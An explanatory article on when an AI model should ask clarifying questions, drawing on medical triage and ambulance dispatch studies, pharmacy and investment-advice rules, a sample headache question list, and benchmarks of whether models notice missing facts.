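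Böttcher and Felder found that the order of a set of medical tests doesn't affect how informative the complete set is, but it affects the expected cost, because an early result can make later tests unnecessary. One of their sequences for bowel cancer starts with a stool test costing $19 or a more elaborate one costing $649, and ends with a $1,400 colonoscopy. A patient moves to the next test only after a positive result. If 2% of those tested have cancer, only 1.7% of patients reach the colonoscopy.

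When there are two questions, their cost formula implies that the assistant should start with the one whose cost, divided by the chance that its reply will end the exchange, is lower. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a parent can give the child's age immediately, at a cost of 0.2, but has to fetch the bottle to read its strength, at a cost of 1. In one case in ten, the child is too young for the assistant to give a dose, so the age ends the exchange. Asking for the age first costs 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 on average. Asking about the bottle first costs 1.2, because parents whose children are too young also have to fetch it. If neither reply can end the exchange, the assistant may as well ask both questions in one message.

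Later questions usually add less than earlier ones. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let their assistant use more words, the average number of questions rose from 1.9 to 5.6, but correctness rose only from 0.537 to 0.553, less than half a percentage point per additional question. Dong and colleagues found that asking a fixed number of questions improved results up to a point, after which the drawbacks of further questions outweighed the gain.

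This suggests that the assistant should ask another question only if the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the drawbacks of asking it, including the loss of any additional users who leave. Before each question, the developer's estimate of p should reflect the replies so far.

Suppose the parent has confirmed that the bottle contains children's liquid. The remaining risk is that 5 mL is a poor dose for the child's weight, and the invented estimates are now a 1% chance of 40 units of harm. Asking about weight could prevent at most 0.4 units of expected harm. If answering is a burden of 0.5 units and the question drives away another 5% of users, who lose 8 units each, the expected loss from asking is 0.9 units. The assistant should therefore withhold the dose until the parent confirms the product, but it shouldn't also ask about weight. It should include the weight range in its answer,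 as in "5 mL for a child of 24 to 35 lb".

The same rule leads to more questions when more is at stake. Dong and colleagues tested it on two guessing games with the same penalty per question. A correct guess earned 1 point for identifying an animal and 10 for diagnosing a disease from a patient's conversation with a doctor. In the medical game, the model kept asking after a rule based on confidence alone would have stopped it.

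The method didn't always stop asking questions in time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cost of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01 across the two games, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. At a cost of 0.20, it scored −0.96, which is worse than the score of 0 for asking nothing. The rule should have prevented this, so the model presumably overestimated how much it would learn from the replies.

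Looking only one question ahead can also make an assistant stop asking too early. For example, a medicine might be dangerous only for patients who are both dehydrated and taking a certain other drug. Learning that a patient meets one of these conditions might not raise the estimated risk enough to change the advice, so neither question seems worth asking alone, even though asking both would be. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their method. A developer can avoid it by grouping facts that interact into a single question.

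Leaving the decision to the model is also risky. Pranav M R and colleagues left details out of a description of a picture and trained models to recover them by questioning a simulated user. When the models could choose when to stop, they recovered on average 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the missing details than when they had to ask one question per detail. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models generally asked for fewer clarifications when they had more reasoning effort available, apparently because they used it to compose a better answer.

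The number of questions an assistant asks is only a rough measure of the time and effort they take from the user. In a study by Pranav M R and colleagues, 76 people described a picture to an assistant, which asked questions and then generated its own version. With a model trained to ask better questions, participants answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture, against 4.9 with the untrained model, and the results matched the original more closely. They also finished sooner, in 440 seconds rather than 534. But the questions and replies were longer, and the whole exchange came to 267 words instead of 195, so the drop in the number of questions overstates how much effort participants saved.

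Dong and colleagues assume every question costs the same, which they describe as a simplification. The fifth question probably annoys people more than the first. In simulations by Pranav M R and colleagues, users become more likely to stop answering as the exchange goes on. With a limit of ten questions, 3% of these users would stop after the first answer and 14% after the ninth. The researchers chose these rates by judgement, so developers should replace them with data on their own users.

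For an agent working on a long task, the value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats the decision to interrupt such a task as a value-of-information problem. For example, asking about the user's hotel budget is much more useful before the agent books a non-refundable room than after.

### Guessing p and H

A developer can measure how many users leave, and can check a sample of replies to estimate how many users answer falsely. The chance of harm and its size are much harder to know. Tuberculosis specialists have the same difficulty, although they have far more data.

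de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed estimates of how probable the disease should be before a doctor treats it without further tests. Calculations from the benefits and harms of treatment gave a threshold of about 2% to 3%. Most doctors said they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. The doctors' estimates of the individual risks were close to those in the literature, so the gap arose mainly when they combined those risks into a threshold. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about a death caused by unnecessary treatment than about a death from a disease they left untreated.

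A developer may have the opposite bias. If an assistant recommends a harmful dose, the company may face a complaint or a lawsuit, but it will probably never hear from the parent who left and guessed. The company then gives the harmful answer too much weight relative to A, and its assistant asks too many questions. Writing down both numbers at least makes the bias visible.

In the gate example, the crossover value of p is inversely proportional to H. If the true harm is 10 instead of 100, the gate is worthwhile only when p is above about 23%. If the harm is 1,000, p only has to be above 0.23%. The developer should therefore try a wide range of values for H and see whether the decision changes. When p is 5%, the gate beats an immediate answer for any H above about 46, so a developer who is confident that H is higher than that doesn't need a more precise figure. The developer should check the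 conditional answer in the same way.

Models can estimate p from the conversation, but their estimates may be least reliable where they matter most. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities matched reality reasonably well in the animal game and less well in medical diagnosis.

### Unequal harms

An average can also hide a group at much higher risk. Suppose that 90% of users have a 2% chance of harm and the other 10% have a 32% chance. The average is 5%, and gating everyone's answer costs 2.5 per user, as before. But the gate isn't worthwhile for the first group. Gating only the second group's answers lowers the cost to 2.27 per user across both groups and spares 90% of users the question.

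To do this, the assistant needs a way to tell the groups apart. A parent who mentions a ten-month-old is more likely to have infant drops than the parent of a four-year-old, so the assistant could ask the first parent and give the second a conditional answer. Böttcher and Felder similarly let both the probability of disease and the balance of benefit and harm vary between patients, whereas Pauker and Kassirer's analysis keeps the balance the same for everyone.

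A gate also mostly burdens people it doesn't protect. Every parent has to find the bottle, but the question prevents an overdose only for those with infant drops. Users without a doctor or pharmacist may lose the most if they leave. Because the formula adds up all harms, 200 delays of 0.5 units each count the same as one child suffering 100 units of harm. Some developers will reject that exchange for serious injuries and set a limit on p regardless of the total. They would still need to count serious injuries among the people who leave.

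### When delay is the danger

So far c has covered only a short wait and some typing, but in an emergency the wait can injure someone. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill, which lowers the probability of disease at which a doctor should treat.

De Rooij and colleagues studied how South African clinicians chose between testing, treating and doing neither for hypothetical patients with HIV. For a stable hospital patient with possible tuberculosis, the clinicians' choices implied treating without a test only if the disease was at least 97% probable. This threshold fell to 23% for an unstable patient. It was 0% if an unstable patient might have tuberculous meningitis, an infection around the brain, meaning that treatment should start immediately.

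The gate formula can include this. Suppose the assistant's answer about ibuprofen ends with a list of signs that a child needs an ambulance, and 1% of the parents asking have a child with one of those signs. If waiting for the list does 300 units of harm to each of these families, the gate adds an average of 3 units per user. Its total at p = 5% rises from 2.5 to 5.5, which is worse than answering immediately. The developer can avoid this increase by having the assistant give the warning signs first and withhold only the dose.

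## Deciding which facts are essential: rules from triage, pharmacy and financial advice

A developer can't work out the value of every possible question while a user waits for an answer. Professions that advise the public have mostly decided in advance which facts an adviser must have for each kind of request, the order in which to ask for them, and what to do if one is missing. Call handlers, triage nurses, pharmacy staff and investment firms all use such rules, and researchers have measured how well some of their lists of questions work.

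### Telephone triage

In England, people ring 111 with an urgent medical problem and 999 in an emergency. The person who answers generally isn't a clinician and reads out questions that software selects. NHS Pathways' *How it works* describes the software that 111 uses and that some ambulance services also use for 999 calls. The software has three modules.

In Module 0, the handler asks whether the patient is conscious, breathing, choking or having a seizure. The handler also checks for a few serious conditions, such as a heart attack or stroke, that callers often name themselves, usually correctly. If a reply is serious enough, the handler sends an ambulance and asks nothing more about symptoms.

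Everyone else goes to Module 1. The handler opens a picture of the body and chooses a set of questions for the main or worst symptom. The questions also run from the most serious possibilities to the least, and each reply determines the next question. The handler can stop as soon as a reply settles the disposition, or pass the call to a clinician. If the caller can't identify a main symptom, the handler asks a clinician for advice. Only clinicians can open Module 2, which they use to handle complex calls and to check handlers' decisions.

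With this order, being asked many questions is usually a good sign, and the NHS tells people who use 111 online that "the more questions there are the less serious it's likely to be."

Many nurses in the United States and Canada use the Schmitt-Thompson protocols, which Barton Schmitt wrote for children and David Thompson for adults. Each protocol covers one complaint, such as a cough or a headache. The nurse checks for threats to life, then asks questions grouped by the level of care they indicate. A "yes" in the first group means an ambulance, in the next an emergency department, in later groups an appointment within hours or days, and in the last care at home. The first "yes" determines the level of care. A nurse who recommends home care also explains which changes should prompt another call.

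Both systems start with immediate threats to life, then cover red flags for the particular complaint, and end with the details. For the feverish baby of three months or younger from the first section, the questions would stop at age, before anyone asked about the bottle of ibuprofen.

### Two ways of sorting patients in emergency departments

Emergency department nurses sort patients face to face, and two of the most common systems use different methods to assign the same five levels of urgency.

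Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, in which a nurse follows the same few steps for every patient. The nurse first considers whether the patient needs a life-saving intervention now, and then whether the patient is at high risk, newly confused or in severe pain. If none of these applies, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the patient will need, such as blood tests or X-rays, and checks the patient's vital signs if several are likely to be needed.

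The Manchester Triage System starts from the patient's complaint. According to the review *Manchester Triage System*, about 20 senior doctors and nurses devised it in the 1990s because triage in the city was chaotic. *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* (Zachariasse, Seiger and colleagues, 2017) describes its 52 flowcharts, which have titles such as "Headache" and "Wounds". The nurse picks a chart and reads down a ranked list of signs, such as "Airway compromise" or "Severe pain". The first sign that applies sets the longest time the patient should wait, from zero to four hours. Each sign has the same level of urgency on every chart.

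The Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester system both miss many very ill patients. *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) combined 27 studies covering about 511,000 patients. Of those who died soon afterwards or went to intensive care, nurses had rated about 82% as urgent. Zachariasse and colleagues studied the Manchester system in 288,663 patients at three hospitals, where nurses identified between 47% and 87% of high-urgency adults, depending on the hospital. Differences in the patients and in the records available for judging urgency may explain part of the variation between hospitals.

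Neither system is clearly better. *Performance of triage systems in emergency care* (Zachariasse, van der Hagen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 66 studies and found more variation between hospitals using the same system than between systems. In one direct comparison, nurses under-triaged 8.3% of patients with the Manchester system and 13.5% with the Emergency Severity Index, but the Manchester system led to more over-triage (recommending more urgent care than the case needs). A more recent comparison by van Wegen and colleagues favours the Emergency Severity Index. *Comment on van wegen et al* (Mirhaghi, 2025) reports that 6.3% of the patients whom the Manchester system placed in its least urgent group died in hospital, compared with 0.8% for the Emergency Severity Index.

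A fixed list seems to make triage consistent over time. *A decade of triage with the Manchester Triage System* (Gräff, Berger and colleagues, 2026) examined 355,135 visits to one German hospital from 2014 to 2023. The system predicted admission to intensive care about equally well throughout, despite staff turnover and the COVID-19 pandemic.

Audits can also show which fact a list is missing. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) applied a set of rules to the records of 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. The rules classed 3.3% of patients as under-triaged and 28.9% as over-triaged, although they drew on treatment records that nurses could not have seen when the patients arrived. One large group of under-triaged patients had needed a drug that the rules treated as a sign of critical illness. In about half of these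 cases the drug was concentrated glucose, which doctors inject for dangerously low blood sugar, and more than half of those patients were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, drugs that can cause it. A question about diabetes medicines, or a finger-prick test, might have identified many of these patients.

### Dispatch on Disposition

English ambulance services have run an unusually large test of gathering more facts before acting. Until 2015, except in the most urgent cases, a 999 handler had at most 60 seconds to find out what was wrong before the clock for the response-time target started. Almost half of all calls had an eight-minute target, so control rooms often sent one or more vehicles before they knew what the patient needed.

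Under a new approach called Dispatch on Disposition, the control room waited to send an ambulance until the handler had reached a disposition or a longer time limit had run out. Turner, Jacques and colleagues (2017), in *Ambulance Response Programme Evaluation of Phase 1 and Phase 2*, compared four services that adopted it in October 2015, with a limit of 180 seconds, with four that did not. They used weekly figures from October 2014 to April 2016 and adjusted for the season, the number of calls and the hours that ambulances lost queuing at hospitals. The services were not assigned at random, so other differences between them could explain some of the results.

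The extra time didn't apply to patients in the greatest danger. Handlers first asked three questions about consciousness and breathing. If the patient wasn't breathing, or was unconscious with noisy breathing, the control room sent help immediately.

The table shows how the pilot services changed relative to the others. Red 1 calls were the most urgent, Red 2 calls also had the eight-minute target, and Green 2 calls were less urgent but still needed a vehicle. All times are measured from when the call connected.

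| Measure | Red 1 | Red 2 | Green 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median time until the control room assigned a vehicle | 12 seconds longer | 60 seconds longer at first, then slowly shrinking | 288 seconds longer |
| Median time until a vehicle arrived | No change | No change | 149 seconds longer |
| Time within which 95% of patients had a vehicle | Fell by 9 seconds a week | Fell by 167 seconds, then by 8 seconds a week | No change |
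| Vehicles assigned per 100 incidents (the service's own) | 10 fewer | 6 fewer | 12 fewer |

Control rooms assigned vehicles to Red 2 patients about a minute later, yet the typical patient waited no longer and the slowest responses became faster. This was probably because control rooms sent fewer unnecessary vehicles, leaving more available for the next call. Turner and colleagues estimated that the change could avoid 10,243 vehicle assignments a week across England. Less urgent patients waited longer, with a typical Green 2 patient waiting about two and a half extra minutes.

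The share of Red 2 patients who got help within the eight-minute target also rose, by 6.6 percentage points. This result is harder to interpret because the new approach started the clock up to two minutes later. Turner and colleagues consider the gain real, since the pilot services held back their vehicles during those two minutes.

Allowing more time for questions had diminishing returns. In Yorkshire, handlers had finished their questions within two minutes on 57% of red calls, three minutes on 84%, four on 93% and five on 96%. South Western Ambulance Service tried a limit of 240 seconds and then 300. The longer limit began to reverse some of the gains in response times, so Turner and colleagues recommended 240 seconds. The evidence against 300 seconds is thin because it comes from one service over one winter.

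The services reviewed incident reports every week and found no serious incident that they attributed to the change. They investigated one delayed response and blamed it on the call handler's actions. The services were judging their own cases, which weakens this as evidence of safety. Turner and colleagues say they couldn't assess effects on patients' health in any detail, partly because there were too few cardiac arrests each month. The trial therefore shows that ambulances could wait for more facts without arriving later at the most urgent calls, but not whether more patients survived.

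The opening questions also needed improving, because in three services they and a few related checks identified only about 46% of Red 1 calls, compared with 74% in the West Midlands. South Central Ambulance Service found that three quarters of the calls it was missing fell under four complaints: breathing problems, fits, strokes and unconsciousness without noisy breathing. It began sending help to all of these immediately. When London introduced the three questions in 2017, the average time to recognise a possible cardiac arrest fell from 65 to 35 seconds. The drawback of such broad criteria is that only 16% of the calls in the main Red 1 group turned out to be cardiac arrests.

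By November 2017, all English ambulance services had adopted the longer questioning time and new categories of urgency. NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme Review* (2018) again found no serious incidents attributable to the changes. But it found a possible rise in repeat calls from people asking when the ambulance would come, which can delay answers to new calls. Services responded by giving call handlers a script that tells callers what to expect.

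According to NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators* (2026), the 240-second limit still applies to all but the most urgent category, and every service must use the opening questions. For some calls in the second most urgent category, services now hold back the ambulance for up to 5 minutes while a clinician reviews the case, and for another 10 minutes so that a clinician can ring the patient. If that time runs out, the call automatically returns to its original place in the queue.

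An AI assistant can't expect the same efficiency gain, because telling one parent a dose doesn't leave less advice for the next. But the trial supports asking a few questions about danger first, so that the remaining questions can safely take longer. It also suggests limiting the questioning, since the last few minutes added little.

### The pharmacy counter

British pharmacy staff learn a short list called WWHAM for customers who want a medicine without a prescription:

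- Who is the medicine for?
- What are the symptoms?
- How long have they been present?
- What action has the person already taken?
- What other medicines is the person taking?

The list fits most minor complaints and takes perhaps a minute. Asking "who" can reveal that the medicine is for a baby, and asking "how long" can show that a cough should be seen by a doctor. The list omits the medicine's strength because the pharmacist is about to hand over a labelled bottle and knows what is in it. A developer who copied WWHAM into an assistant would therefore leave out strength, the fact that matters most to the parent with the ibuprofen. WWHAM also has no letter for pregnancy or allergies, so staff have to remember to ask about them.

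Researchers audit pharmacies by sending simulated patients, who pose as customers with a prepared story and record what staff ask. Such studies have repeatedly found that staff leave out questions, particularly about other medicines. Staff also tend to ask less when a customer requests a product by name than when the customer describes a symptom. A named request makes the decision look already made, much as "how many mL of ibuprofen?" does. A developer can prevent this kind of lapse by having the software check that each essential fact is present before it releases an answer. (Online pharmacies do something similar with questionnaires, which depend on truthful replies.)

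### Investment advice

Under Article 25(2) of MiFID II, the EU directive on investment services, a firm must obtain information about a client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including the ability to bear losses) and objectives (including tolerance for risk) before it advises them. If the firm doesn't obtain this information, it must not recommend anything, under Article 54(8) of Delegated Regulation 2017/565. The firm remains responsible for the assessment even if software makes the recommendation.

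The rules are lighter when the firm sells without advising.

| Service | What the firm must find out | If the client doesn't supply it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment advice, or managing the client's portfolio | Knowledge and experience, finances and objectives | No recommendation |
| Selling a complex product without advice | Knowledge and experience | The firm warns that it can't tell whether the product is appropriate, and may then sell it |
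| Carrying out the client's own order for a simple product, such as a listed share | None of these | The firm tells the client that it hasn't assessed the purchase, and carries out the order |

In terms of an assistant's options, the first row is a gate, the second allows an answer with a warning, and the third is close to an immediate answer. The gate applies when the client relies on the firm's judgement about what suits them, and an assistant could use the same test. It can explain what a bond fund is without knowing anything about the user, but the answer to "should I move my savings into this one?" depends on whether the user needs the money next year.

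The EU also distinguishes between facts and preferences. Firms must ask the clients they advise whether they want sustainable investments. If a client doesn't answer, guidelines from the European Securities and Markets Authority allow the firm to treat the client as neutral and carry on. The firm can't make a similar assumption about the client's ability to bear losses.

One weakness of this arrangement is that a client who refuses to answer an adviser's questions can often click past a warning and buy the same product without advice. The rule's existence also isn't evidence that clients end up with better investments. EU negotiators provisionally agreed in December 2025 to amend parts of the regime, so a firm should check which version applies on the day it gives advice.

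### Do fixed lists ask too much and refer too many?

The most common complaint about scripts is that they make everyone answer irrelevant questions and then send too many people to hospital. NHS Pathways provides some evidence for this, since even Community Pharmacy Devon's *Pharmacy First Referrals Requiring Escalation*, which defends the system to pharmacists, calls it "risk-averse".

Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, studied 98,946 calls to 111 in north-west England. A handler without clinical training questioned each patient using NHS Pathways, and then a clinician, usually a nurse, called back and questioned the patient again using different software. The handlers rated 70,428 of the patients as needing care within two hours, and 21% of these went to an emergency department in the next 24 hours. The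 clinicians gave that rating to only 19,984 patients, 46% of whom went to an emergency department in the same period.

This comparison somewhat favours the clinicians because they spoke to the patients last, and a patient who has just heard a nurse say "go to hospital" is more likely to go. The handlers' rating may have been reasonable for some patients who then followed a nurse's advice to stay at home.

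By being cautious, the handlers also caught more of the sickest patients. Hospital staff later classed about 3,000 of the patients as needing very urgent care or immediate resuscitation. The handlers had rated 53% of them as needing care within an hour, and the clinicians only 23%. Some clinicians also appeared to under-triage patients far more often than others, even after Sexton and colleagues allowed for differences between the calls.

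Some over-referral therefore results from trying to miss fewer emergencies, and whether it is justified depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A service can also reduce over-referral by adding a second stage of assessment. The Independent reported on trials in London and the West Midlands in which clinicians rang back some patients in the second most urgent ambulance category and advised nearly half of them to use something other than an ambulance. An assistant could likewise use a short, cautious list to find people who may be in danger, and refer doubtful cases to a clinician rather than straight to hospital.

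The complaint about irrelevant questions is weaker when the list runs from most to least serious, because the people who are asked the most questions are those who can most safely wait. Cutting questions may also be risky. Sexton and colleagues found that the clinicians' shortest calls had 1.66 times the odds of ending in non-urgent advice for someone who was admitted to hospital within a day. But the short calls may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that longer questioning would have helped.

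Scripts do lead to unnecessary questions when they use the same list for requests that don't need it, such as the one about the missed dose of amoxicillin.

### Writing a list for an assistant

These practices can guide a developer outside medicine as well. Take the tenant who asks how long they have to contest an eviction.

The developer should write a separate, short list for this type of request, with only the facts that could change the answer. In this case, those are the state, the type of document the tenant received and the date it arrived. The size of the flat and the reason for the missed rent might matter to a lawyer preparing a defence, but neither usually changes the deadline.

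Before these questions, the assistant should ask whether a court has already set a date or anyone has said that officers are coming to remove the tenant. If either is true, the tenant needs a lawyer or a legal aid office today, and the assistant should say so before asking anything else.

In its first message, the assistant should give any advice that is safe however the user replies. It should warn the tenant that deadlines can be short and mention that legal aid offices handle such cases, so that a tenant who then closes the app still has something useful. It shouldn't include a typical deadline, because the advice has to be correct for everyone who might receive it.

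The assistant should give a reason for each question, which can be as short as "deadlines differ between states". EU rules require investment firms to explain why they assess suitability. Writing the reason down also helps developers test the question. If nobody on the team can say which reply would change the answer, the team should drop the question.

The developer also has to decide in advance what the assistant does if the user doesn't know an essential fact. A tenant who can't name the type of document can read out its heading or send a photo. If that fails, the assistant can hand over to a person or give the advice for the most urgent possibility. Handlers on 111 have a fallback like this for callers who can't choose a main symptom.

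An assistant also needs a rule for when the user stops replying. If an ambulance service has held a less urgent case overnight and nobody answers the follow-up call in the morning, NHS England requires the service to raise the patient's priority. An assistant can't send an ambulance, but it can make sure its last message before the user goes silent contains the most important instruction.

Finally, the developer should review the list against cases that went wrong, as South Central Ambulance Service did, and remove questions whose answers never change the advice. Otherwise the list tends to grow, because bad outcomes suggest new questions and nobody complains about the old ones.

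### A question list for a headache

The list below shows how a developer might apply these rules when an adult in Britain writes, "I've got a headache. What can I take?" The list uses widely recognised warning signs, but a clinician should review it before anyone relies on it.

The assistant can shorten the opening questions, since someone typing about their own headache is conscious and breathing. Cardiac arrest is also very unlikely. Turner and colleagues found none among the 5,005 headache calls in the records they analysed from four ambulance services. If the user is asking about someone else, the assistant should first check that the person is awake and behaving normally. For a child, it should switch to a different list.

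The assistant starts its first message with the urgent advice. The user should call 999 if the pain came on suddenly and is the worst they have ever had. They should also call if the headache comes with weakness on one side, trouble speaking or seeing, confusion, a fit, or a fever with a stiff neck or a rash. If other people in the building have headaches too, everyone should go outside and then call for help, because the cause could be carbon monoxide. The assistant then asks the first three questions in the table, and asks the other two in a second message.

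| Question | Reason | Reply that changes the advice | If the user doesn't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do you have any of those signs, or have you hit your head recently? | The cause could be a bleed, a stroke or an infection | Any of the signs: 999. A head injury: urgent assessment, in an emergency department if the user takes a blood thinner | Treat a possible sign as a yes |
| Are you pregnant, or have you given birth in the last six weeks? | A headache can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, and ibuprofen is usually unsuitable in pregnancy | More than 20 weeks pregnant, or a recent birth: ring the maternity unit now. Earlier in pregnancy: avoid ibuprofen | Avoid ibuprofen until a test settles it |
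| If you're over 50, is this a new kind of headache, with a sore scalp or pain in the jaw when you chew? | Inflamed arteries can cause blindness | See a doctor the same day | Ring 111 today |
| What have you taken today, including cold remedies? | Many products contain paracetamol | Recent paracetamol: wait before the next dose, and count it towards the daily limit | Read the packets, or ask a pharmacist before taking more |
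| Do you have any long-term illness or allergy, or take any regular medicine? | Some people can't safely take ibuprofen, and a few need less paracetamol | An ulcer, kidney or liver disease, a reaction to a painkiller, or a blood thinner: ask a pharmacist which painkiller is suitable | Ring a pharmacist with the packets to hand |

The assistant doesn't ask where the pain is, whether it throbs, or how the user has been sleeping. A doctor might need those details to diagnose migraine, but they wouldn't change the advice about a first dose of paracetamol. It also doesn't ask how often the user gets headaches, because it can give the relevant advice without waiting for a reply. The answer should mention that taking painkillers on many days each month can itself cause headaches, and suggest seeing a GP if the headaches keep coming back.

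If a user is 30 weeks pregnant, the assistant stops at the second question on the list and tells her to ring the maternity unit now, without asking what medicines she has at home. Another user has a cold, with no warning signs and no regular medicines, but two hours ago he drank a cold remedy containing a gram of paracetamol. The assistant asks him every question on the list, then tells him to wait at least another two hours before taking more paracetamol.

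## Checking whether a model notices that a fact is missing

A prepared question list, like the one for headaches, covers only requests the developer expected. For any other request, the model has to notice on its own that an essential fact is missing. Researchers have built several tests of this ability, and developers can apply the same methods to questions from their own assistant's users.

### How to build a test

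The tester starts with a complete question and its correct answer, removes one fact that the answer depends on, and sees whether the model asks for it. The complete question might be "My three-year-old weighs 14 kg and the bottle says 100 mg per 5 mL. How much ibuprofen can I give?" The incomplete version leaves out the strength printed on the bottle. The tester keeps the complete version as a control, because the model should answer it without asking anything.

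If a test contained only incomplete questions, a model that always asked for more information would get full marks, so the test also needs complete questions as controls. The tester can then measure how often the model asks for the missing fact when a question is incomplete and how often it answers without asking when a question is complete. Low scores indicate under-asking on the incomplete questions and over-asking on the complete ones.

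Deleting a detail from a question is a fair test of whether a model should have asked for it only if the answer depends on that detail. Wen and colleagues deleted "moderate-to-severe" from a question about how the drug methotrexate treats eczema, and the research agent's report still got full marks, so this deletion isn't a fair test. When they deleted the mention of tonsil surgery from a question about a drug that controls bleeding, the report shifted towards patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

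Deleting a fact can also turn a request into a different one that is complete. *LHAW* gives the example of a request to find all users aged 18 to 34. Without the ages, it becomes a request to find all users, and an agent has no reason to ask for clarification.

To check whether each deleted detail was needed, *LHAW* ran AI agents several times on each shortened task. If the agents always failed, the detail was critical. If they reliably succeeded, *LHAW* labelled the deletion "benign". Benign tasks serve as extra controls because the agent doesn't need to ask a question. When all the agents reached the same "wrong" result, a language model also checked whether they had completed a different, valid task.

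The test should also omit the kinds of facts that real users omit. In *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 students read civil court cases for two minutes each and then described them from memory to a legal assistant. The law students mentioned 86.6% of the details that the outcomes depended on, while students without legal training mentioned only 68.1%, although their messages were nearly as long.

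### Puzzles with a provable gap

People can disagree about which facts a legal or medical question needs. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) avoids this problem by using puzzles with exact rules. It writes each puzzle as a *constraint satisfaction problem*, the same arrangement of variables, rules and a target that the first section used to define an underspecified request. A program can then prove which missing value would determine the answer.

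In their simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the target is how many she has now. The rule is

eggs now = eggs at the start − eggs eaten

The puzzle gives the number of eggs Janet ate but omits how many she had at the start. The model chooses from a list of possible questions, which includes "No questions needed". It should ask for the starting number. Asking how many she ate is wrong.

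A model needs to ask at most one question to solve any puzzle in the benchmark. In the logic puzzles, it gets rules about a person called Alice, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and must work out whether she has some other property. In the planning puzzles, it must find the quickest way to rearrange a set of blocks without knowing exactly how they are stacked. Only the planning set includes problems with no missing facts, so the logic and maths sets can't be used to test whether a model asks unnecessary questions.

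This is how often four of the models chose a correct question, without worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step.

| Model | Logic | Planning | School maths in words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 50% | 42% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37% | 47% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 24% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 8% | 91% |

An ordinary search program that looked up to ten steps deep got 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 93.9% of the planning puzzles right.

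A model can fail to identify a missing fact even when it could solve the puzzle with that fact. Li and colleagues repeated the scoring using only puzzles that the model could solve once it had the missing fact. Gemini's accuracy rose from 47% to 54% on planning but stayed at 37% on logic.

Huang and colleagues extended this approach to puzzles with several missing facts. Their benchmark, MT-InfoSeek, contains 5,251 problems in logic, maths, gene regulation and medical diagnosis, plus the guessing game 20 Questions. It uses their measure *k* from the first section, which is the smallest number of facts sure to settle the answer.

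Suppose the model is told only that an animal can swim, and that it must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. To be sure of identifying the animal, the model needs to be told whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers, so *k* is 3. But if the animal is a shark, the answer about gills is enough. Huang and colleagues test the model on every possible answer to a problem, so it can't do well by always guessing the most likely one.

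The study tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and several smaller open models on three tasks. The tasks were to count the missing facts, identify the smallest set of facts that would settle the answer, and request facts one at a time until ready to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and some larger open models took only part of the test.

On the logic problems, the models claimed that nothing was missing only 0.6% of the time. The question's wording probably lowered that rate, since asking a model how many facts are missing hints that some are. When two or more facts were missing, the models gave the right number less than half the time. With two missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. No model named the exact set of missing facts in more than 40% of problems with two missing, or 20% with three, and telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little.

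When the models asked for facts themselves, they often stopped asking too early. They usually learned more of what they needed by asking over several turns than by sending the same number of questions at once, because they could use each reply to choose the next question. This is a reason not to put every question in one message, although a human user would have to wait through the extra turns. On the simpler maths problems, however, models did worse when limited to one question per turn, because many guessed the answer after the first reply.

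For most models, a poor first question made little difference if the second asked for a needed fact. Huang and colleagues compared runs on logic tasks in which the first question asked for a needed fact with runs in which only the second did. For 12 of 14 models, the share of runs that ended with enough information differed by no more than 5 percentage points between the two groups.

A model can have the right facts and still answer incorrectly. Huang and colleagues gave different models the same finished list of questions and replies from the game 20 Questions, and some identified the object much more reliably than others.

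### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Puzzle tests tell the model to look for a missing fact, which users don't do. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compares what models notice when told to look with what they do when given only the question. It uses 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Some are ambiguous because they leave out a year or a country, as in "Who was the president?"

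Most of the ten models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but they typically answered more than 95% of the time when given the same questions to answer. The Claude models asked the most clarifying questions, but for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

These figures probably overstate the gap between noticing that a fact is missing and asking for it. The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent awareness was only a tendency to say "ambiguous". The prompt also discouraged questions by telling the models to answer. Even so, a developer can't assume that a model will ask for a missing fact just because it can identify what's missing when prompted.

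When Su and Cardie supplied relevant Wikipedia passages, the models' answers improved but they asked clarifying questions even more rarely, apparently because the passages made the original questions look answerable. An assistant that searches the web for eviction deadlines might similarly find a clear, authoritative page about the wrong state.

Wen and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in deep research agents. They rewrote questions from three benchmarks to remove the scope, technical terms or user's preferences. They then sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. The table shows the results for one benchmark, ResearchQA, with all three kinds of detail removed.

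| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |

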